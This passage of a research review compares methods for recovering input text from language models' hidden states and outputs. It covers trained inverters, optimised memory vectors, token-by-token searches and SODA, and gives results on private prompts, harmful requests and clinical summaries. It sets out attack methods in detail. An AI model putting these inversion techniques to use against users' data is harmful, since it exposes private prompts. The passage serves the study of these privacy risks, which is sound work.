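| 8B, 32 tokens | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 8B, 64 tokens | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
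| 3B, 16 tokens | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 3B, 128 tokens | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3B, 256 tokens | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

As texts grow from 8 to 64 tokens, ROUGE-2 falls by about two thirds and ROUGE-1 by about 40%, but the topic score falls by only 12%. Recovery of names declines little at first and then sharply. For the smaller model, the entity score is 0.69 at 16 tokens and 0.41 at 128.

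A lower ROUGE-1 score can still mean more matching words in total. A score of 0.62 on 8 tokens is about 5 matches, 0.36 on 64 tokens is about 23, and 0.30 on 256 tokens is about 77. Many of the extra matches are probably words like "the" and "of", which any two long English texts share. That may also be why ROUGE-1 stops falling at 128 tokens. Pairs of neighbouring words rarely match by chance, and the inverter recovers only about 7% of them at 256 tokens.

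Nobody has measured what BERTScore pure guessing would get at 256 tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that the 0.63 at that length is well above the 0.40 of their random-pair control, but the control used 16-token passages and vectors from Mistral-7B. The topic score of 0.68 is better evidence that the vector still conveys the subject, since common words shouldn't raise it. It equals 3.4 out of 5 on the judge's original scale, where 3 means a closely related subject in the same field.

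The 64-token reconstructions range from nearly right to largely invented. For a passage about the film *Rush Hour 2*, the inverter got the title, director, screenwriter and star. It also wrote that the previous film came out in 1998, which is true but isn't in the passage. One of the models must have supplied that from general knowledge, and the director's name may have come from there too. Another passage describes a 1982 record on which a singer used a pseudonym, partly to hide from the police. The reconstruction kept the pseudonyms and made up a guitarist who used his real name because nobody else in the band had a driver's license. This reconstruction has a ROUGE-1 of 0.21 and a topic score of 0.8.

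Because each length had its own adapter, the decline can't come from using an inverter on lengths it wasn't trained on. But the adapters for longer passages are larger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the adapter's last matrix has about 75 million weights at 16 tokens and 1.2 billion at 256, and by default Zhao and colleagues trained on 640,000 passages whatever the length. A shortage of training data may therefore explain some of the decline on long passages. Layer 10 may also suit short passages better than long ones.

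### Vectors made to carry a text

A hidden state is a by-product of predicting the next word. To find out how much text a language model can read from one vector, researchers have built vectors for that purpose alone. The procedure in *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) is as follows:

1. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary, with a random embedding.
2. They place it in front of the text to be stored, followed by the marker that ends a text.
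3. They freeze the whole model and adjust only the new embedding, so as to raise the probability of the text.
4. They stop when the model, given only the new token, writes the text exactly, or after 3,000 steps.

Each text needs its own embedding. The tests used 20 short and 20 longer chunks of an English blog post, and 20 chunks of a Spanish university website. The blog post was chosen for being recent, so that the models would not have seen it in training. The table gives the number of texts that each model repeated without error.

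| Model | Numbers in the vector | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For the largest model, the optimisation took about 18 seconds per short text and two minutes per long one. GPT-2 failed on nine of the short texts, although its vector has over 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number and 23 tokens need fewer than 400. So the model that reads the vector can be the limit even when the vector has far more capacity than the text needs.

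Kuratov and colleagues used much the same method to look for the maximum. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce book extracts of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% of the tokens right. For strings of random words, the maximum was 792 tokens. They also measured information gain, which is the drop in the text's total cross-entropy when the model receives the vector:

$$C_H = H_{\mathrm{LM}} - H_{\mathrm{LM+vector}}$$

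For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits on books, 4,800 on fan fiction published after the model's training, and 4,500 on random words. The number of tokens halves from books to random words, but the gain hardly changes. If a text's cross-entropy is below the model's limit, the vector can store all of it. Above the limit, the vector removes a roughly constant number of bits, and the model has to guess the rest. A text's length therefore matters only because it affects how unpredictable the whole text is.

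The limit of 4,900 bits is about 7% of the vector's raw capacity. It is still about 70 times the 71 bits needed to encode a 16-token Wikipedia passage, a rough estimate from the *Rep2Text* training losses. A limit on how much the decoding model can read from its input is therefore very unlikely to explain why *Rep2Text* recovers only half of such a passage.

A model needs enough layers to reproduce long texts from one vector. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, cut models off after a few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and measured how many tokens each could reproduce perfectly from one vector. Qwen3-8B averaged 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36.

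These optimised vectors are quite unlike hidden states, however. Tarasov and colleagues found that equally good vectors for the same text can be nearly perpendicular to each other, depending on the learning rate. They also looked for a small set of directions that would work for every text. On SmolLM2-1.7B, a shared set of 256 directions let them store an average of 742 tokens for the 50 texts used to fit it, but only 8.7 for 50 new texts. An adapter trained to produce such vectors would have no simple rule to learn. The model also doesn't seem to use the vectors as it uses text. When Tarasov and colleagues put a vector in front of the text it stored, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the right continuation, fell from 62% to 41%.

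A trained compressor falls between the two cases. Sastre and Rosá compare their results with 500xCompressor, which trains an encoder to compress a text into one token's key-value pairs and can then handle new texts without further optimisation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it reached a ROUGE-1 of about 0.6 on texts of around 200 tokens, while *Rep2Text* got 0.30 at 256 tokens. The comparison is loose, because the key-value pairs hold more numbers than one vector and the *Rep2Text* model was smaller. Still, much of the gap is probably because the compressor's encoder was trained to produce a representation that could be decoded back into text, whereas the target model in *Rep2Text* was trained only to predict the next word.

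### From token accuracy to exact match

Even an inverter with 99% accuracy per token will usually get something wrong in a long text. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is the accuracy per token raised to the power of the number of tokens:

| Accuracy per token | 32 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,112 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 7.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
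| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

An inverter needs 99.93% per-token accuracy to have an even chance of reproducing a 1,000-token text exactly, so its exact-match rate on long texts can be zero even when its reconstructions are nearly perfect.

Real errors aren't independent, so exact match can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. With vec2text, accuracy per token fell as texts grew longer, so exact match dropped faster than predicted. Optimised vectors can fail more drastically. In one test by Tarasov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when it received the true preceding tokens at every step. If errors were independent at that rate, it would write about 110 tokens on average before the first mistake. When it had to build on its own output, only 0.4% of the tokens were right, because the second token was wrong every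 time and everything after it continued from that mistake.

To avoid this, they stored the text one token at a time. They optimised the vector until the model wrote the first token correctly, then the first two, and so on, and stopped when they could no longer get a perfect copy. On book extracts, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly (standard deviation 380). When they stored 1,568 tokens at once, accuracy was 99.96% if the model was given the true preceding tokens (teacher forcing) and 40% if it was not. An inverter that writes text can have the same problem, so its accuracy under teacher forcing is a poor guide to what an attacker would recover.

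Errors can also be concentrated in certain texts, which makes exact match higher than the formula predicts. On the NoRobots requests, which average 89 tokens, the trained all-position inverter of Dong and colleagues had a token F1 of 65.8. At that score the formula predicts practically no exact matches, but 13% of the reconstructions were exact, presumably those of short or easy requests. On the longer SyntheticGPT texts, token F1 was higher, but none of the reconstructions were exact.

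### Prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Specifying any possible text of 4,112 tokens takes about 70,000 bits, more than a single 65,536-bit vector can hold. This limit does not apply to all-position inversion, because each token adds its own 4,096 numbers. Dong and colleagues used Token Basis Selection to recover a 4,112-token medical prompt from the nearly 17 million numbers in its hidden states at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

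For a single prompt of 4,112 tokens, token F1 was 86.88 and cosine similarity to the original was 95.19 out of 100. On the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, the search at its best settings reached an average token F1 of 97.9 for counselling questions, 96.7 for descriptions of medical symptoms, and 92.1 and 94.5 for two sets of coding problems. The type of text seems to matter at least as much as its length, though one prompt is not enough to show how quickly scores fall at around 4,000 tokens.

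At 97.9% accuracy per token, a 384-token prompt has about a 0.03% chance of being recovered perfectly, so the lack of exact matches on the long Llama-3 prompts is expected. The errors in one such prompt, a counselling question about a dispute between separated parents, change little. For example, the search returned "boyfriend" where the original has "friend". The right token was the third closest match, so Dong and colleagues suggest that a beam search over the closest candidates might recover it.

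More accurate searches can reproduce some long prompts exactly. On the 50 longest prompts from one of the coding collections, the same search on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, reached a token F1 of 99.8 and reproduced 64% of the prompts exactly. If errors were independent, 99.8% accuracy would give a 64% exact-match rate only for prompts of about 220 tokens. These prompts are probably longer, in which case most of the errors must fall in a minority of them.

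SipIt, the token-by-token search of Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one wrong token would spoil all that follow. The mistake would show up at the next step, because almost surely no candidate would then match the observed vector. The number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the text. For 4,112 tokens, the worst case is about 530 million trials. If SipIt again had to try only 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, as it did on 10-token texts with Llama-3.1-8B, it would need about a million.

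## Comparisons between target models: size, family and tuning

Some models' hidden states are easier to turn back into text than others'. Researchers measure this by keeping the inversion method fixed and changing the target model. These comparisons are always somewhat confounded, because two models usually differ in width, depth, vocabulary and training data at once.

### The same inverter on four models

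The layer sweeps in *Rep2Text* also allow a comparison between its four targets, all base models, because the sweeps all used the same decoding model, learning rate and batch size. The table gives ROUGE-1 on 16-token Wikipedia passages at each target's best layer and at three roughly matched depths.

| Target model | Best layer | A third of the way up | Halfway | Near the end | Entity score at best layer |
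|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The two Llama models differ by only 0.02 at every depth. Mistral-7B is 0.04 to 0.07 ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, although both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Family therefore mattered more than size here. But the Llama pair may understate the effect of size, because Meta made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training it further.

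Gemma-7B has a clear lead only near the end. Because its entity score is low, an attacker who wants names would rank the models differently from one who wants the wording.

Differences between the tokenizers complicate the ranking. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, Llama-3's 128,000 and Mistral's 32,000. A smaller vocabulary splits text into more pieces, so 16 Mistral tokens usually cover fewer words than 16 Llama tokens. If Zhao and colleagues cut the passages with each target's own tokenizer, Mistral's texts were shorter and probably easier to recover. That could explain part of Mistral's lead over Llama, but not Gemma's lead, since Gemma's passages would have been the longest.

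The adapter also varies slightly between targets. Only the adapters for Gemma-7B and Llama-3.2-3B need the learned projection in the skip path, because these models use vectors of 3,072 numbers. This difference can't explain the ranking by itself, because the two models ranked first and last.

### Larger target models

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues inverted hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, which has three times as many parameters. They used the same texts for both targets and measured length with Llama's tokenizer. Each score is the average of an inverter's gist and detail scores at its best layer.

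| Decoding model and training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supervised reconstruction | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3-4B, after 1 round of DPO | 0.472 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-4B, best round of DPO | 0.624 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, supervised reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after 1 round of DPO | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to answer questions directly | 0.439 | 0.433 |

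No gap between the targets exceeds 0.031. The larger target is slightly easier to invert with Qwen3-4B after reconstruction training, but harder with Qwen3-0.6B. Size could still matter, because the targets come from different families. If Mistral models are easier to invert, as in *Rep2Text*, that could mask a tendency for larger models to be harder to invert.

When each target decodes its own hidden states, scores are higher on Mistral than on the smaller Llama, but much of the improvement probably comes from the larger decoding model. Activation oracles score 0.423 on Llama and 0.496 on Mistral, and LatentQA scores 0.475 and 0.516. When Qwen3-4B decodes the hidden states of both targets, the gains are smaller or absent.

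Dong and colleagues compared sizes within the Llama family, using the vectors of all tokens. Their largest target, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. With the same settings for both models, Token Basis Selection reached a token F1 of 88.3 out of 100 on counselling prompts for the 70B model and 78.5 for Llama-3-8B. They suggest that wider hidden states may retain more information.

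The evidence for that is weak. The shared settings didn't suit the smaller model, which reached 95.0 with a different set of search directions and 97.9 with a different distance measure and a lower learning rate. The 70B average also seems to rest on only four prompts. Dong and colleagues plot the search's progress on four, one of which failed to converge and scored 72.9. If the other three scored about 93.5, the average would be 88.3 with a standard error of about 5.1, close to the published 5.2. The small sample is understandable because the 70B search took about seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

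The trained T5 inverter did about as well on the 70B model as on Llama-3-8B, though the 70B model has more than eight times as many parameters.

### Qwen and Llama with every token's vector

Family made a larger difference than size in the searches too. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on long coding prompts from the same collection, using hidden states from each model's middle layer. Token F1 was 98.9 for Qwen. For Llama, it was 80.7 at best with the same distance measure, and 92.1 with cosine distance.

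Dong and colleagues rule out vector width and parameter count as explanations for the difference between Qwen and Llama. Qwen's vectors are slightly narrower than Llama's, with 3,584 numbers instead of 4,096, and both models have about four billion parameters up to the middle layer. To compute attention, a model multiplies each vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Qwen2.5 then adds a learned constant, or bias, to each result, and Llama-3 doesn't. Dong and colleagues suspect that this bias explains the difference, perhaps by amplifying features of the input, but they didn't test the idea because it would mean pretraining a Llama model with the bias.

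Part of the idea seems doubtful. Attention weights add up to one, so a constant added to every value adds the same vector at every position, whatever the text, and that vector can't carry information about the input. The constants in the queries and keys could still matter, because they change which positions a token attends to.

The test conditions differed as well. The search worked back through 14 layers for Qwen and 16 for Llama. Dong and colleagues used the 50 longest prompts for Qwen but the 25 longest for Llama, so the Qwen set includes shorter texts.

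### Vocabulary and length in output inversion

The widest comparison of sizes comes from a search that uses a model's outputs instead of its hidden states. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, introduce Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), which looks for the input that makes a model produce the observed next-token probabilities. It needs the model's weights. For each input position $i$, it keeps a list $z_i$ with one number per vocabulary entry, and gives the model a blend of embeddings:

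$$w_i = \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/\tau)\,E$$

Here $E$ is the embedding matrix and $\tau$ controls how sharply the blend favours the highest-scoring tokens. The search proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with every number in $z_i$ at zero, so that every token has equal weight.
2. It computes the model's next-token probabilities for the blend, measures how far they are from the observed ones, and adjusts $z_i$ to reduce the distance.
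3. It shrinks all the numbers slightly towards zero. From time to time it also clears the optimiser's memory of past steps or restarts from random values, to escape dead ends.
4. After each adjustment, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position and checks whether this text reproduces the observed outputs. If so, it stops.

This method refines the vocabulary-weighting search that recovered no tokens in Dong and colleagues' tests. Skapars and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the shrinking step and to removing a standard correction from the optimiser.

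The test covered five models, with 1,000 strings of random tokens at each length from 1 to 10. Because the tokens are random, guessing fluent text doesn't help. The table gives the percentage of strings recovered exactly, with the average over all ten lengths in the last column.

| Target model | Parameters | Layers | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
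| TinyStories | 33 million | 4 | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 85 million | 12 | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 24 | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3 billion | 36 | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that input length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. Input length has a clear effect in every row of the table. The GPT-2 results support their conclusion about parameters, since a model with about 18 times as many was equally easy to invert.

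The effect of vocabulary size is less certain. A vocabulary three times as large allows about 2,300 times as many seven-token strings, which in principle makes the search much harder. But only the two Qwen models have the larger vocabulary, so its effect can't be separated from Qwen's other differences. Model size also seems to matter within the Qwen family. At five tokens, recovery fell from 67.4% for the smaller model to 42.4% for the larger one, although both have the same vocabulary. The researchers tuned the search separately for each model, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the search settings differ.

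These results don't transfer directly to hidden states. They are most relevant to the last layer, because the full set of next-token probabilities determines the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. When SODA received all the probabilities for a single output token of the TinyStories model, it recovered 99.9% of random strings of up to three tokens. This is in effect a search from one last-layer vector, though the model was very small and the inputs were very short.

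### Base models and tuned versions

None of these four papers applies the same inversion method to both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The two studies by Zhao and colleagues used different versions of Llama-3.1-8B but differ in too many other ways to show whether instruction tuning makes hidden states easier or harder to invert.

Dong and colleagues ran the same search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which had further training on code. On coding prompts, the general model had a token F1 of 98.9 and an exact match rate of 12.9%, while the coding model had a token F1 of 99.8 and an exact match rate of 64%. They conclude that specialisation makes a model's hidden states more vulnerable on texts from its own field.

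However, the two models may not have been tested on the same prompts. A score of 12.9% isn't possible with 50 prompts, because each exact match adds 2 percentage points. It fits 4 out of 31, which suggests the general model was tested on fewer prompts.

### Recognising the base model

Dong and colleagues also measure how far fine-tuning moves hidden states. They use the autoencoder test that an attacker can run to check whether an unknown model was derived from a public one.

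The attacker trains a separate autoencoder for each candidate base model, then sends the same texts to the unknown model. If $r_i$ is the rebuilding error of the autoencoder for base model $i$, the attacker picks

$$\arg\min_i \{\, r_i : r_i \le \tau \,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold on the error. If every error exceeds it, the attacker treats the model as unrelated to all the candidates.

Dong and colleagues compared 201 derivatives of Llama-3 (75 fine-tuned models, 70 made by merging the weights of several models, and 56 with small trained adapters) with 13 independent models. Although each autoencoder was trained on only 500 texts, the errors for most derivatives fell in a different range from those for the independent models. They traced the few exceptions to models with misleading names. A combined test with autoencoders for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 identified the base model almost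 perfectly.

Some of these cases are easier than they look because the independent models include Llama-3.2-3B, which an attacker could rule out just from the length of its vectors. They also include a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which matters for the next experiment.

### Searching with the base model's weights

Dong and colleagues then used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a substitute to recover text from two models: Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a version of Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they describe as Llama-3 with additional post-training. They ran Token Basis Selection on the middle layer, first with the substitute's weights unchanged, and then after training the substitute for three passes over general requests to imitate the target's hidden states. All scores below are token F1 out of 100, with the same search settings.

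| Source of the hidden states | Weights used in the search | Counselling prompts | Coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Its own | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, unchanged | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, trained to imitate | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3, unchanged | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3, trained to imitate | 30.8 | 16.7 |

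Substitution lowered token F1 by about 60 points on both kinds of prompt, and imitation recovered at most 11 of those points. The first row is only an approximate baseline because it comes from a search on Llama-3 using Llama-3's own weights, and the other two models might be easier or harder to invert using their own weights.

A small shift in the hidden states can be enough to cause this loss. For a text $x$, the fine-tuned model produces hidden states $h_F(x) = h_B(x) + e$, where $h_B(x)$ is the base model's hidden states and $e$ is the shift. The search looks for input embeddings that make the base model output $h_F(x)$. Even the true text's embeddings leave a distance of $\lVert e\rVert$, so the search can often get closer by moving away from them. The nearest vocabulary entry may then be a different token. The autoencoder test still works under the same shift because it only identifies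 which family the vectors come from.

Dong and colleagues conclude that post-training protects better than fine-tuning because Llama-3.1 was harder to attack than the medical model, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Their detection test also classified a version of Llama-3.1-8B as independent of Llama-3, so the two models may differ in more than post-training.

A trained inverter handles the difference between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 far better than the search does. Dong and colleagues trained T5 on hidden states from Llama-3.1 and applied it, unchanged, to those of Llama-3. Token F1 was 78.6 on counselling prompts and 40.6 on coding prompts, which they describe as close to its results on Llama-3.1. The inverter only needs the shifted vectors to resemble the ones it was trained on, whereas the search has to find embeddings that reproduce the shifted vectors.

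## Which words, names and numbers are recovered

Inverters that read a single vector usually recover a text's subject but not its names and numbers. A search that uses every token's vector can recover names and numbers exactly while getting "the" wrong.

### From the subject to the exact word

On 16-token Wikipedia passages, the inverters in *Rep2Text* averaged 0.86 to 0.92 for topic, 0.64 to 0.75 for entities, and 0.25 to 0.42 for ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. The ranges don't overlap, so the order is the same for every combination of target and decoding model. The sizes of the gaps are less informative, because a language model rated topic and entities and sometimes gave full marks to a wrong name of the right type.

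*Rep2Text* did especially well on a passage about the actor Phil LaMarr, whom vec2text renamed David A. Smith. Its reconstruction had a token F1 of 0.94 and a BLEU score of 0.89. Those scores allow for about one wrong word in 18, so it must have recovered nearly all of the name and the birth date (January 24, 1967).

The inverter did worse on the list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards. It kept the form of the heading and the sentence after it, but changed "37th" to "80th" and "18 films" to "14 films". Vec2text also got both numbers wrong, writing "59th" and "eight films", but its token F1 was higher (0.91 against 0.77) because it kept more of the wording.

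Wrong details are often close to the right ones. The inverter reconstructed a passage headed "1825 in Wales" almost verbatim, but with the heading "1840 in Wales". Alessandro Guiccioli (1843–1922) became Gustave de Beaumont (1840–1921). A list of four Singaporean actors became another list of four Singaporean actors, with only one name in common. The vector seems to have encoded the period or the group of people, and the decoding model then filled in a specific year or name.

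The inverter recovers some rare names, but its training data may explain why. In a 64-token passage about a German submarine, it correctly reproduced "Germaniawerft F46", the make of the diesel engines. Wikipedia uses nearly the same technical description in many submarine articles, so an inverter trained on Wikipedia could supply the name once it had identified the subject. It had no such repeated text to draw on for a passage about a television tuner chip. It wrote a plausible specification sheet for a radio device, giving a frequency of 2.4 GHz and a power consumption of 0.1 W instead of the chip's dimensions and supply voltages. The judge rated this output 0.8 for topic and 0 for entities.

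In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the Llama inverter scored higher on detail questions than on gist questions (0.624 against 0.593 after four rounds of DPO), which seems to contradict this order. But a detail question doesn't have to be about a name or a number. For a request to write a quiz about social media habits, the detail question was what type of questions the quiz should include. The gist judge is also strict, giving 0 to an answer with the right category but the wrong specifics.

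DPO did little to improve the recovery of exact names and numbers. Over successive rounds, anchor F1 gradually fell for the Qwen3-4B inverter and stayed about level for the Llama one. Wikipedia texts are full of such facts, but their preference pairs provided little training signal for recovering them. Both reconstructions had a detail score of zero in 22.6% of these pairs, and the preferred one had the higher score in only 61.8%.

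### Harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues also ran two case studies on texts unlike their training data, using last-token vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AVPO's inverter reconstructed the text from the vector, and Qwen3-32B answered fixed questions from the reconstruction. Three competing decoders, activation oracles, LatentQA and the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV), were trained on questions and answers and answered directly from the vector. UAV uses the same kind of adapter as AVPO.

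The first set contains 250 harmful requests from five public collections, averaging 16 tokens, with 25 in each of ten categories such as fraud and malware. One question was what the user wants, at a high level, and the other was which of the ten categories the request fits. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

| Method | Intent | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No text (floor) | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Activation oracles | 0.54 | 0.63 |
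| LatentQA | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| UAV | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AVPO after 4 rounds of DPO | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Original text (ceiling) | 0.99 | 0.85 |

An intent score of 0.77 is about 3 on the judge's scale from 0 to 4, which means the right goal with a vague or slightly wrong target. On category, AVPO came close to 0.85, the score possible with the original text. Part of its lead on category may come from Qwen3-32B, which is probably better at choosing from a list of ten options than decoders trained to answer open questions about a vector.

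In one request, a user asks whether to start taking a herb that an unaccredited practitioner says will cure all illnesses. Before DPO, the inverter wrote about a supplement called NeuroBoost, a name it made up, and scored 0. After DPO, it wrote about a new health product that the user doesn't know whether to trust, and scored 0.75. Activation oracles and LatentQA both answered that the user was asking about medicine prescribed by a doctor. Both answers identified the subject, but an auditor who relied on them would have missed why the request is risky. When another request was for a podcast script about why women are inferior to men, LatentQA described it as points on why women are better than men.

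### Clinical summaries

The other case study tested the recovery of more exact facts. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to rewrite notes that medical examinees had written about standard practice cases, turning each note into one sentence. Each sentence gives the patient's name, age, sex, main complaint and, usually, one further finding, in that order. The 250 sentences average 31 tokens.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within 2 years | Sex | Complaint | Further finding |
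|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text (floor) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Activation oracles | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| UAV | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| AVPO after 4 rounds of DPO | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Original text (ceiling) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

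No method recovered the patient's name more than 9% of the time, even though a first name or surname alone counted as correct. The decoders trained on questions invented a name in 87 to 99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 6 to 10%. AVPO gave no name for 94% of patients before DPO and 87% after.

DPO improved the complaint score from 0.38 to 0.51, which is roughly the level of the other decoders and means a partly correct answer on the judge's scale. It also removed most of the inverter's lead over guessing on age and sex. Accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.27 on age and from 0.96 to 0.70 on sex, while the answering model scores 0.20 and 0.70 with no text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rewards rarely emphasised such attributes.

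AVPO scores 0.12 on the further finding, which is about three times the best competitor's score but still very low. Under its instructions, the judge can give 0.25 to a wrong answer of the requested type.

The 250 sentences describe only ten fictional patients, 25 sentences each, so they are far from 250 independent tests. AVPO's 3% for names is seven or eight sentences, which could all be about the same patient. The floor scores also fit a set of ten patients, since a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.70 on sex if seven patients had the same sex, and 0.20 on age if two were about the guessed age.

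The name comes first in the sentences, as far as possible from the token whose vector the decoders read. That distance may partly explain why names were recovered so poorly, but it can't be the whole reason, because the further finding comes last and was recovered little better.

### Leaving out and making up

One input sentence describes a Ms. Montgomery, aged 44, with irregular periods and hot flashes. AVPO's reconstruction described a 45-year-old woman with the same complaints but didn't name her. UAV and LatentQA both called her Ms. Smith. A reader can see that the reconstruction lacks a name, but nothing in the other two answers shows that "Smith" is a guess, so the reader might look up the wrong patient's file.

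Much of this difference comes from how the decoders were trained. The question-trained decoders were trained only on questions that the text could answer, so when asked for a name, they produce one even if the text doesn't give one. An inverter trained to reconstruct text gets no question. It writes a likely sentence, and a clinical sentence can begin with "A 45 year old woman" as easily as with a name.

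The kind of training text matters too. The *Rep2Text* inverter also learned by reconstruction, but from Wikipedia, where a biography opens with its subject's name. It can't write that opening without naming someone, so it makes up a name, such as Gustave de Beaumont.

AVPO's rewards in the DPO stage favour omitting a detail over inventing one only slightly. A wrong name and a refusal to answer both get a detail score of 0, so only the anchor reward differs between them. For example, the sentence about Maria Lopez has six anchors. A reconstruction that has three of them and no others gets an anchor F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. If it also contains "Silva", "250" and "Lisbon", its anchor F1 falls to 6/12, or 0.5. With a weight of 0.3, the inventions lower the total reward by only 0.05, and a pair of outputs needs a difference of more than 0.2 to enter the training set. AVPO's rate of invented names was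 already low before DPO, which raised it from 6% to 10%.

This result is partly due to Qwen3-32B, which guessed an age and a sex but never a name when given no text. The question-trained decoders answer directly from the vector, without a second model that might decline to guess.

The scoring also counts placeholders and initials as invented names. Activation oracles answered "NAME_1" in two of the three clinical cases that Zhao and colleagues show in full, probably because the training data includes public chat logs whose publishers had masked people's names. That answer is wrong but wouldn't mislead anyone, so the 99% overstates how often activation oracles would mislead a reader about someone's identity.

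The study counts inventions only for names, but the inverter also made up other facts. One input sentence describes a 17-year-old with sharp chest pain who hasn't had a flu vaccine. Before DPO, the inverter added a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. The question-trained decoders also added a sore throat, and all three added warfarin, a blood thinner. The question asked for a medication, symptom or history finding, which may have prompted them to name a drug.

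### Searches that stumble over common words

Słowikowski and Majewski found nearly the opposite pattern when they searched for GPT-2 Small's input text using the last-layer vectors of all its tokens. Working from left to right, their method adjusts a continuous vector $e$ at each position until the model's hidden state matches the observed one. It then tests the vocabulary entries closest to $e$ and keeps the first that reproduces the observed state.

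On 450 web texts of ten tokens each, the inverter got 542 tokens wrong. Of these, 417 began with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary marks the start of a new word. The most common errors were on "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The inverter almost always recovered names, technical terms and digits.

They explain this by the geometry of the embedding matrix. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $v^*$ is the right token, $E_{v^*}$ is certain to be the closest entry to $e$ when

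$$\lVert e - E_{v^*}\rVert_1 < \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{v \neq v^*}\lVert E_v - E_{v^*}\rVert_1$$

The right-hand side is half the distance from the correct token to its nearest neighbour. This distance is small for common short words, because many embeddings near them point in almost the same direction, so $e$ has to be very accurate. A surname or a digit is farther from its neighbours, so a rougher $e$ still leads to the correct token.

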